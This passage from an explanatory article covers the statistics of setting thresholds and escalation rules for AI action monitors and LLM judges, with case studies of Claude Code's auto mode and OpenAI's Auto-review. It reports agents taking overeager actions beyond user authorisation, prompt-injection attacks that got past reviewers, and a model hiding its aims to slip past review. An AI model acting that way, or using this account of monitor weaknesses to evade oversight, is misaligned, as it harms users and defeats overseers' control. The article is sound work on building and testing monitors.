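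Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated the problem in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using the same two normal curves as the running example. They drew 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, with half of each kind on average. For each dataset, they chose the threshold that kept one error rate at or below 5% on that sample. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over five separate parts of the data, did no better.

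### What a small sample can show

Anthropic's test of the monitor in Claude Code included 52 dangerous actions, and the monitor missed nine of them (17%). A 95% interval for the true miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. If the true rate were 30%, the monitor would miss nine or fewer of 52 about 3% of the time, and if it were 9%, the monitor would miss nine or more about 4% of the time. In the running example, false accepts would cost 450 a day at a 9% miss rate and 1,500 a day at 30%.

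The miss rate is also uncertain when a test finds no misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n bad cases is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is approximately 3/n, which is therefore the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence. So if the monitor had caught all 52 actions, its miss rate could still have been nearly 6%. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% at the same confidence takes about 300 bad cases with no misses.

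### Capping one error rate

Tong and colleagues turn this arithmetic into a rule for choosing a threshold. Their version caps whichever error matters more. To keep the miss rate below a cap α, with a chance of at most δ that the true rate exceeds it, the steps are:

1. Set aside n labelled bad cases that played no part in training the monitor, and sort them by score.
2. For each position j, counting from the lowest score, calculate the probability of fewer than j misses in n cases if the true miss rate were exactly α.
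3. Find the largest j for which this probability is at most δ, and put the threshold at the j-th lowest score.

With 52 bad cases, a 10% cap and a δ of 5%, the rule sets the threshold at the second-lowest score, where the sample miss rate is 2%. The naive choice is the sixth-lowest score, where the sample miss rate is 9.6%, but the true miss rate has a 58% chance of exceeding the cap.

If even the lowest score fails the test in step 3, there are too few bad cases. The smallest workable n is ln δ / ln(1 − α), rounded up. For a 1% cap at 95% confidence, that is 2.996 / 0.01005, or 299 bad cases. Here is what several caps would require in the running example:

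| Cap on the miss rate | Fewest bad cases | Random actions to label, on average | Good actions rejected at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 | 63% |
| 5% | 59 | 5,900 | 36% |
| 10% | 29 | 2,900 | 24% |
| 20% | 14 | 1,400 | 12% |

The last column is worth checking before labelling starts, because some caps can't be made worthwhile by adding labels. For a monitor with a d′ of 2, a 1% miss rate costs about 6,270 a day, compared with 5,000 for accepting everything. Using the minimum sample also means rejecting more good actions, because the threshold has to be the lowest score of any labelled bad case. With 299 bad cases, that threshold would typically reject about 80% of good actions instead of 63%. More labels would reduce the share rejected.

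The rule holds for any shape of score distribution, whether or not the scores are calibrated, but it requires the labelled bad cases to be independent draws from the same population as future ones. Fifty bad actions from five long sessions therefore provide much less information than fifty from separate sessions.

When the event to be detected is rare, there can be too few labelled cases to guarantee even a modest cap on the miss rate. Tong and colleagues applied their method to 6,365 records used to forecast state-led mass killings, only 60 of which preceded one. Using half of the 60 to train the model leaves 30 for setting the threshold, and the lowest cap that 30 cases can guarantee at 95% confidence is 9.5%. The researchers suggest that a 20% cap, at 90% confidence, might be reasonable for forecasters who will accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases.

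### Testing a list of thresholds

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, offer a more general procedure:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
2. For each candidate, suppose that its true error rate is above the cap, and calculate how likely a sample with so few errors would then be.
3. Keep the candidates for which this probability is small enough, after allowing for the number of candidates tried.
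4. Use any threshold that remains, such as the one with the fewest false rejects.

The allowance in step 3 matters a lot when bad cases are few. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and a δ of 5%, each has to pass at 0.25%. If the true miss rate were 10%, a sample of 52 bad cases would contain no misses 0.42% of the time. That is above 0.25%, so no threshold could pass, even one that missed none of the 52. Fixed-sequence testing instead starts with the strictest threshold, moves towards more lenient ones and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, and a threshold with one miss in 52 passes, as it does under Tong and colleagues' rule.

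The procedure also assumes that cases are independent and come from an unchanging population. Its advantage is that it works with almost any measure of error, including precision, several error rates at once or the average cost itself. The tests of JEV also used a cautious rule to choose thresholds.

### Guarantees that hold on average

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule that needs fewer labels. To cap the miss rate, the engineer counts the labelled bad cases that a threshold would accept, adds one, and divides by n + 1, where n is the total number of labelled bad cases. The engineer then uses the highest threshold for which the result is at most the cap. The added one stands for the next bad case, which the rule pessimistically counts as a miss. A 1% cap requires 1/(n + 1) to be at most 1%, so 99 labelled bad cases are enough.

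However, this guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that it is an average over both the labelled sample and the new case, but an engineer has only one sample. With 99 bad cases and a 1% cap, the true miss rate averages 1% across all possible samples, but it exceeds 1% for 37% of them and 2% for 14%. Tong and colleagues' rule needs 299 bad cases because it limits the chance of exceeding the cap to 5%.

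An experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows the same spread. They used 1,000 labelled images of the gut to set a 10% cap on the share of tumour pixels that a model misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the miss rate exceeded 10% in nearly half of the splits.

A guarantee that holds on average suits a company that sets thresholds for hundreds of customers or chooses a new one every week, because lucky and unlucky samples balance out. A guarantee that holds with high probability is better for a team that sets one threshold for a year.

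The conformal rule also requires an error measure that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The miss rate meets this requirement, but total cost can rise because a stricter threshold rejects more good actions. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes two repairs. One replaces each case's loss with its worst value at any stricter threshold, and the other does the same to the sample average. Neither helps with total cost, because the strictest threshold rejects every good action, so the repaired cost in the running example could never fall below 9,900 a day. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on the chosen threshold being stable when the sample changes by one case, and that a monotone loss is only one way to ensure this.

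### Judges that may abstain

Several groups have applied these methods to AI judges that give a verdict only when they are confident enough. The guarantee covers the share of wrong verdicts among the cases the judge decides.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) guarantees that this share will be below the target for at least 90% of labelled samples. Its judge models compare two texts, and a verdict counts as right if it matches the human preference. A cheap model judges first, and stronger models see only the cases it is unsure about. To estimate confidence, the method shows the model example judgments from up to five annotators, one annotator at a time, and averages the results. Fixed-sequence testing on 500 labelled cases then sets the thresholds.

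Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, use the same guarantee and procedure but change the confidence score. They found that human agreement did not always rise with Jung and colleagues' score, so they trained a small neural network to rank cases by how likely the judge is to agree with people. Training it took about 3,000 further examples per dataset.

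*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) guarantees its target error rate only on average. Its judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, and its confidence comes from the averaged probabilities, which cancels any preference for the answer shown first. For a 10% target, the number of errors plus one must be at most 10% of the number of labelled cases the judge decides.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), by the same three researchers, covers factual questions. The judge first relies on its own knowledge, searches the web if unsure, and abstains if still unsure. The guarantee holds with 95% probability for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance.

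| Method | Benchmarks | Target error | Achieved | Share decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | TL;DR (summaries) | 10% | Target met in 90.8% of runs | 56% |
| Jung and colleagues | Chatbot Arena (chat answers) | 15% | 14.2% on average; target met in 91.0% of runs | 63% |
| Jin and colleagues | AlpacaEval, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, TL;DR | 15% | Target met in 43% to 95% of runs | 37% to 85% |
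| *SCOPE* | MT-Bench, RewardBench, Chatbot Arena | 10% | 9.7% to 9.9% on average | 25% to 98% |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, on Qwen3-8B's answers | TriviaQA, NQ-Open, PopQA, HotpotQA | 20% | 12% to 18% on average | 14% to 100% |

The corrections make a difference. When Jung and colleagues left them out and chose the GPT-4 threshold whose sample error met the target, the threshold met the target on new cases in only 48% of runs on TL;DR and 54% on Chatbot Arena. When they treated GPT-4's confidence as accurate, the target was met in 42% and 0.1% of runs, respectively.

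Jin and colleagues' method reached the guaranteed 90% in only two of eight settings, and Jung and colleagues' score did no better in the same tests. Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to confidence scores that do not rise steadily with agreement, but this is probably not the whole explanation. Fixed-sequence testing is valid in any order chosen beforehand, so a poor ranking should make the judge abstain more often without violating the guarantee. Chance variation in the test cases may also have made some runs count as failures, but it is unlikely to explain a drop from 90% to 43% by itself.

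*SCOPE* came very close to its target in experiments, but the guarantee in its theorem does not always hold. Suppose a judge is wrong on 12% of cases whatever its confidence. No threshold can then bring its error rate down to 10%. Yet there is a 28% chance that its ten most confident verdicts on the labelled cases are all correct, and a threshold that admits just those ten passes the test. The judge would then start giving verdicts, and 12% of them would be wrong. This problem did not appear in the experiments, probably because the scores they used did separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

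*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* has a similar gap, which it acknowledges in its appendix. The proof covers one pair of thresholds, but the main results come from searching many pairs and keeping the one that lets the judge decide the most cases. With a full correction for the search and a 20% target, the share of cases that a Qwen3-8B judge decided fell from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. According to the paper, this correction is much stricter than necessary, since neighbouring thresholds select almost the same cases.

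The paper also found that, at the same target on HotpotQA and without the correction, the judge decided 55% of cases with 200 labels, 74% with 1,000 and 77% with 1,500. Small samples mostly reduced coverage, and the benefit of each extra label shrank quickly. But these judges were wrong on 20% to 30% of cases, so even 200 labels included dozens of errors to use in setting the threshold.

### What the guarantees do not cover

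All of these methods assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by using answers from one set of models to choose thresholds, then applying them to answers from other models. The thresholds still met the target in more than 90% of runs. An attacker who adapts to the monitor would violate the assumption much more severely.

A guarantee may also bound the wrong kind of error. The four judging papers bound the total share of wrong verdicts, which makes sense when wrongly preferring answer A is as bad as wrongly preferring answer B. For a monitor of rare harms, total error is as misleading as accuracy. A 5% cap on total error would rule out the running example's best threshold, which gives a wrong verdict on 9.2% of actions, but would allow a monitor that accepts every action.

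The remedy is to cap each kind of error separately. *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, an example for the statistics package MAPIE, sets a minimum precision of 80% for verdicts that an answer is made up and 85% for verdicts that it is sound, and lets the judge abstain on at most 20% of cases. On simulated scores, the chosen thresholds gave precisions of 87% and 93% on new cases, and the judge abstained on 8%. The 85% target amounts to a 15% cap on the false omission rate, which is too easy to meet when bad cases are rare. Capping the miss rate instead avoids that problem.

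Errors in the labels carry over to the threshold. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) found that they can make Tong and colleagues' rule too cautious, and it offers a correction. For example, if the threshold is the lowest score among 299 cases labelled bad, one harmless action mislabelled as bad can set it. Mislabelling attacks as harmless is more dangerous, because if labellers overlook the same subtle attacks as the monitor, those attacks never enter the sample of bad cases and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

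In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a language model separate from the judge labelled answers as correct or incorrect by comparing them with reference answers. With a 15% error target on NQ-Open, a Qwen3-14B judge decided 56% of cases under those labels, but none under labels that required an exact match with the reference. The measured error stayed below the target with both sets of labels, because each guarantee covers error as measured against its own labels.

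### Which cases to label

People usually review what a monitor rejects, so labels tend to accumulate there. Those labels measure precision but reveal nothing about misses. In the running example, the monitor accepts about 9,040 actions a day, which fall into two groups:

| Calibrated score | Actions | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% (just below the threshold) | 1,680 | 17 |
| Below 0.5% | 7,360 | 9 |

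Labels for cases just below the threshold, along with some just above it, are the most useful for deciding whether to move it, because they show where the calibration curve crosses the cost threshold. Labelling a random sample of the lower group is the only way to find bad actions that the monitor confidently scores as safe. If the monitor consistently misses some kind of bad action, the true number in that group could be far higher than nine.

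Because actions near the threshold are more likely to be selected under this plan, each label needs a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose the engineer labels 500 actions from each group and finds five bad ones near the threshold and one in the lower group. Each label near the threshold stands for about 3.4 actions, and each label in the lower group for about 14.7. The estimate is 5 × 3.4 + 1 × 14.7, or about 32 misses a day. Without the weights, the estimate would be six bad actions in 1,000, or about 54 misses a day.

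Almost half of that estimate comes from a single label, so the lower group shouldn't be neglected. Dividing 1,000 labels into about 400 near the threshold and 600 below it gives the most precise estimate of total misses. Even then, the typical error is about 13 misses a day, compared with 15 if the engineer had picked 1,000 accepted actions at random. Concentrating labels near the threshold helps the engineer decide where to set it, but does little to improve the estimate of total misses.

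The selection rules above count every labelled bad case equally, so they do not apply directly to a sample chosen by score. An engineer who wants the guarantee that one of these rules provides should keep a separate, purely random sample of actions and not use it to tune the monitor or its prompt.

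## Using two thresholds and passing doubtful cases on

So far, the system has had to accept or reject every action itself. At the running example's threshold of 1/51, both verdicts have an expected loss of 0.98. If having a stronger judge or a person decide would have a lower expected loss, the system should escalate the action to them. Escalation requires two thresholds. The system accepts actions below the lower one, rejects those above the upper one and escalates those in between.

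### The three-way rule

Let r be the cost of a review, and suppose for now that the reviewer is always right. For an action with a probability p of being bad, the expected cost is p × C_FA if the system accepts it, (1 − p) × C_FR if it rejects it, and r if it escalates it. Escalating is the cheapest of the three when p lies between

r / C_FA and 1 − r / C_FR

This cost-based approach is usually called Chow's rule, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits it to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for equal error costs, in which the cost of a review is a fraction c of the cost of an error and the thresholds are c and 1 − c. If the two kinds of error have different costs, the band between the thresholds is not centred on 0.5.

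Suppose a review takes half a minute of an engineer's time, so r is 0.5 in the running example's units. The system then accepts actions whose probability of being bad is below 1%, rejects those above 50% and escalates the rest. These thresholds correspond to criteria of 1.0 and 3.30 on the evidence scale. Each day the system escalates about 1,640 actions, of which 74 are bad. It accepts 16 bad actions without review and rejects only about 15 actions outright. The daily loss is about 1,618 units, compared with 2,165 for the best single threshold.

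| Review cost | Accept below | Reject above | Reviews a day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 90% | 4,295 | 606 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 50% | 1,640 | 1,618 |
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 10% | 857 | 2,116 |
| 0.98 or more | 1.96% | 1.96% | none | 2,165 |

The middle band vanishes when the two thresholds meet, which happens at

r = (C_FA × C_FR) / (C_FA + C_FR)

or 50/51 in this example. This limit is always below the cost of the cheaper error. So a review that costs more than one false reject is never worth buying, however serious a false accept would be, because the system can simply block the action instead.

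### Reviewers who make mistakes

Now suppose the reviewer wrongly accepts a share m of the bad actions it sees but never rejects a good one. Escalating an action then costs r + p × m × C_FA, and the thresholds become

r / [(1 − m) × C_FA] and (C_FR − r) / (C_FR + m × C_FA)

If the reviewer misses one bad action in ten, the lower threshold rises only from 1% to 1.1%, but the upper one falls from 50% to 8.3%. For an action that is 30% likely to be bad, blocking has an expected loss of 0.7. Escalating has an expected loss of 2, which is 0.5 for the review plus 1.5 for the chance that the reviewer lets a bad action through. The system should therefore block the most alarming actions itself and send a fallible reviewer only the mildly suspicious ones, though many people would instinctively do the opposite.

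### Two thresholds on a miscalibrated score

Miscalibration can make one threshold wrong without affecting the other. The overconfident monitor from earlier, whose log-odds are twice what they should be, scores a true risk of 1% as 0.01% but still scores 50% as 50%. With a review cost of 0.5, only the lower threshold needs to move. If the engineer leaves it at 1%, the system escalates too few actions, 186 a day instead of 1,640, and accepts 56 bad ones. The daily cost rises from 1,618 to about 2,890.

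*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) pointed out that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. An engineer can also set thresholds without using probabilities, by trying pairs of points on the ROC curve and keeping the pair with the lowest total cost on labelled cases. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), this method has worked better than Chow's rule on real datasets. *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (2005) connects the method to a generalised form of Chow's rule.

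An engineer who would rather cap errors than price them can get a similar band from the guaranteed-abstention methods in the previous section.

### Auto mode's two stages

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, is a deployed example of escalation from one AI stage to another. Fixed rules first let through actions with little potential for damage, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which runs in two stages on the same model:

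1. A fast filter answers yes or no to blocking in a single token, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it answers no, the action runs.
2. If it answers yes, the model reads the same prompt again with a different final instruction, which asks for careful reasoning. Only this second answer can block the action.

Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot argue its way past them. Anthropic reports these error rates:

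| | False rejects, ordinary traffic (10,000 actions) | Misses, real overeager actions (52) | Misses, synthetic data leaks (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, like the branch deletion.

In the table, the second stage clears 95% of the good actions that the filter flags (8.1 out of every 8.5) and 11% of the overeager ones (10.4 out of every 93.4). It receives only flagged actions, so it can release some of them but can't catch bad actions that the filter accepted. Whether that helps depends on how rare bad actions are and how much worse it is to release a bad action than to keep a good one flagged.

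If 1 in 1,000 of the actions reaching the classifier is bad, the second stage prevents about 80,900 false rejects per million actions and adds 104 false accepts. The second stage is therefore worth using as long as a false accept is less than about 780 times as harmful as a false reject. Above that ratio, the filter would do better alone. The break-even ratio is roughly inversely proportional to the base rate of bad actions, so at a base rate of 1 in 100 it is only 77.

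The figure of 780 is rough, partly because it combines error rates from different datasets. The false-reject rates come from Anthropic employees' ordinary use, while the miss rates come from actions that an employee had refused or that someone flagged afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed could be harder to catch. The extra misses are also only about five of the 52 actions. The 95% interval for that share runs from about 3% to 21%, which puts the break-even ratio between 400 and 2,500. On the synthetic data leaks, the same calculation gives about 2,100.

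In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which does not authorise overwriting the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent evaluation on tasks deliberately ambiguous about what the user had authorised. A test of ambiguous cases will probably give a different miss rate from a test of clear violations.

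More information has helped, although rewording did not. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode by inserting synthetic dangerous actions into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Auto mode has no upper threshold, so even the most alarming command goes to a second stage, which approves about one in nine of the dangerous actions that reach it. Under the rule for fallible reviewers, auto mode should reject the most clearly dangerous commands without a second review. Anthropic has since moved in that direction with "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending code or secrets outside the company.

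### Why a retry makes false rejects cheap

When auto mode blocks an action, the session continues. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block, so a false reject usually results in one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands control to the user, or ends the session if there is no user to ask.

Anthropic says retries make false rejects tolerable, but retries also weaken the case for the second stage. If each retry wastes half a minute, 780 retries waste six and a half hours, and the second stage is worthwhile only if the average false accept does less damage than that. Deleting the wrong branch would often do less, but leaking a password or damaging a production database probably would not.

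The limit of 20 blocks makes some retries more disruptive than others, which this arithmetic leaves out. A session containing nothing dangerous would reach the limit after about 5,000 checked actions with both stages, but after about 235 with the filter alone. Users who had to step in that often might switch the monitor off. The second stage may well be worth having for that reason, but the argument depends on how people react to repeated interruptions rather than on the burden of a single retry.

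### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and networks it can reach. Codex must ask permission for anything beyond those limits. In April 2026, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, described a second AI agent that answers these requests in place of the user. They illustrate its workload with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

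| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex found a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

In this design, a fixed boundary rather than a score decides what to escalate. That makes the first stage predictable, but the system allows any harmful action an agent can take inside the sandbox. The boundary is also the main way to control the number of reviews. In its *Auto-review* documentation, OpenAI advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the boundary with narrow exceptions instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more.

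The seven denials are weak evidence about the reviewer's precision. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. At that rate, it would deny about six or seven of 720 requests even if users would have approved them all, so most of the seven could be false rejects. But users sometimes approve things they shouldn't, so a denial that contradicts a user is not always a mistake.

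Trębacz and colleagues measured the catch rate on artificial cases because ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions. For prompt injection (hostile text that the agent reads and that gives it new instructions), it denied 99.3% of the resulting attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although the researchers considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. On a third test, MonitoringBench, the reviewer caught 96.1% of the hard cases, meaning it denied at least one action in the sequence.

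An outside test gave a less favourable result. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of several coding agents. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.0% of attempts succeeded with no restrictions and 5.8% with Auto-review, so the reviewer and the sandbox together stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have worked. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of which reviewer is better, since the Claude models resisted almost every attack even without a reviewer. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

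OpenAI does not claim that Auto-review guarantees security. Its testers misled the reviewer into approving commands that the user had not authorised. The reviewer also offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could write harmless-looking requests or do damage inside the sandbox. If the reviewer denies three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50, the system interrupts the agent. A user can approve a denied action, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it.

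### A cheap judge that escalates when unsure

A monitor that gives a usable score can escalate the cases it is uncertain about. Li and colleagues tested this with JEV, the judge that returns label probabilities without writing text. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for OpenAI's GPT-6, and its median response time was 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89. Over 4,850 judgments from three public benchmarks, JEV was only 1.7 points less accurate than GPT-6.

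The gap was small overall but varied widely between tasks. JEV was within about two points of GPT-6 when a judge could get the answer directly from the text, as in judging the quality of a chat reply or checking a claim against a supplied document. It trailed by 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles, where a judge has to work the answer out.

In the combined system, JEV compares each pair of answers in both orders and averages the probabilities. If the larger probability reaches the threshold, JEV's verdict stands, and otherwise GPT-6 decides. A threshold of 0.9 is the symmetrical form of Chow's rule with c = 0.1, since the system escalates whenever JEV's estimated risk of error exceeds 10%. Li and colleagues tested thresholds that they had fixed in advance:

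| Test set | Threshold | JEV alone | Combined | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340 pairs) | 0.90 | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270 pairs) | 0.90 | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE (400 pairs) | 0.95 | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, new answers (170 pairs) | 0.99 | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

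On the first two sets together, the combined system was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of its cost. It could beat GPT-6 on RewardBench because the two judges made different mistakes there, and most of JEV's were in verdicts it was less confident about. The last two rows come from a live test on new material that the researchers chose because JEV was weak on it. The system kept GPT-6's accuracy by escalating most pairs to GPT-6, so it saved much less.

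### Choosing the escalation threshold from 100 labels

The thresholds in the last two rows come from a more cautious selection rule than the first two. Both rules start from labelled cases that both judges have already judged. For each candidate threshold and each case i, let d_i be 1 if the combined system is right where GPT-6 alone is wrong, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if the two agree. The simple rule picks the threshold that escalates least while keeping the average of d_i at −0.02 or above, which means losing no more than two points of accuracy. The cautious rule applies the same limit to a lower confidence bound:

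average of d_i − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

Here s is the standard deviation of the d_i and n is the number of labelled cases. On 100 PPE pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, so it passed the simple rule. Its lower bound was −4.3 points, so under the cautious rule the threshold rose to 0.95, which lost none.

In 40% to 50% of repeated draws from RewardBench and JudgeBench, the simple rule's threshold lost more than two points on the remaining pairs, regardless of the number of labels. The cautious rule cut this to about 5% with 96 labels. Choosing separate thresholds for the two benchmarks cut it to 0.6%, because a lenient threshold that is safe on RewardBench lets errors through on JudgeBench.

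The formula can be unreliable with small samples. If the combined system and GPT-6 agree on every labelled case, s is zero and the threshold passes even with ten labels. With 100 labels and no losses, the true loss could still be almost three points, by the same calculation as for a monitor with no misses. So the 5% figure describes how the rule performed on these benchmarks and is not a guarantee.

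The rule also counts every error equally. A monitor of rare harms would need to replace d_i with a difference that weights each error by its severity, and 100 randomly chosen actions would again include too few bad ones to measure that difference.

### When the first judge is confidently wrong

Escalating only low-confidence cases cannot correct mistakes that the first judge makes confidently. Li and colleagues found this weakness on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers while keeping their content the same. Among pairs where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 1.5% when the wrong answer was the plainer one and 7.9% when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. On the harder pairs, those with the more elaborate wrong answer, the combined system would score a point lower than GPT-6 with the threshold at 0.9. To match GPT-6, it would need a threshold of 0.99 and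 have to escalate 76% of these pairs.

Escalating by confidence was no better than escalating at random when the judge had to check long answers for false claims without any reference text. JEV agreed with the human labels on 53.5% of these answers, but its average confidence was 0.91, and it was no more confident when right than when wrong. A stronger judge would have helped little anyway, since GPT-5.4 agreed with only 56% of the labels.

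### When both judges make the same mistake

The second judge helps only where it is right and the first is wrong. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that JEV got wrong, which is why escalation worked so well there. No escalation threshold would correct the other 15 errors.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found much more overlap. They compared JEV with three low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on tasks such as grading essays and rating chatbot replies. On JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of tasks, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Systems that started with JEV and escalated to one of these models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. More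 expensive models from the same companies repeated almost as many of the errors.

Two differences between the studies probably explain much of the gap. GPT-6 was far more accurate than JEV on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. In the other study, the low-priced models were often no more accurate than JEV, and the labels were human ratings. The human raters disagreed about most of JEV's confident errors, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an unclear standard.

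Shared errors also appear on questions with clear answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard, the models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

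The effect on a monitor follows from a short formula. Suppose two judges each miss a share m of bad actions, and the system blocks an action if either judge rejects it. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m at 20% and no correlation, the second judge cuts the misses from 20% to 4%. With a correlation of 0.56, it cuts them only to 13%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured that correlation among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when judging pairs of answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues convert the average correlation among n judges into an effective number of independent ones:

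n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

For those three models it is 1.4. This measures how much the votes reduce statistical noise and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

A less similar judge does not always solve the problem, because it may also be less accurate. In the same study, leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. A panel that included them scored 91.5%, below the 93.3% scored by the three leading models from different companies. Agreement between judges is also a poor test for shared errors because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, models that share a consistent mistake never contradict each other on it.

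In the three-way rule, m has to be the reviewer's miss rate on the cases that the system escalates. A second judge might miss 5% of bad actions overall but 40% of the ones that the first judge found doubtful. With m at 40% and a review cost of 0.5, the band worth escalating shrinks from 1–50% to 1.7–2.4%, and the second judge is hardly worth running. A reviewer with information that the first judge lacked, such as a person who can ask the user what they meant, is more likely to catch those cases, provided the person is still paying attention.

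## What rare targets do to human screeners

Most cases that reach a monitor's reviewers are harmless, and this alone can make the reviewers miss more of the bad ones. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, where prevalence means the base rate. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with volunteers who searched for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) reports that the miss rate was about four times as high when only 1% did. The volunteers could look at each image for as long as they liked, so lack of time does not explain the increase.

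Jeremy Wolfe's review, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016), reports similar effects in newly trained airport screeners and in cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer. In the most realistic test, reported in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers in that work only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases, half of them cancers, in one laboratory session.

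| Searchers | Prevalence compared | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, simulated luggage | 50% and 1% | 7% | about 30% |
| Cytologists, Boston | 50% and 2% or 5% | 17% | 30% |
| Cytologists, South Wales | 50% and 2% or 5% | 27% | 42% |
| Radiologists, mammograms | 50% and about 1% | 12% | 30% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The laboratory readers also flagged more of the healthy women's mammograms, 27% compared with 20% in the clinic, although that difference could be due to chance.

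The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the readers less careful in the laboratory. The researchers had little choice about the design, because readers in a clinic would notice if half of the mammograms showed cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal cases.

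### A higher criterion or weaker evidence

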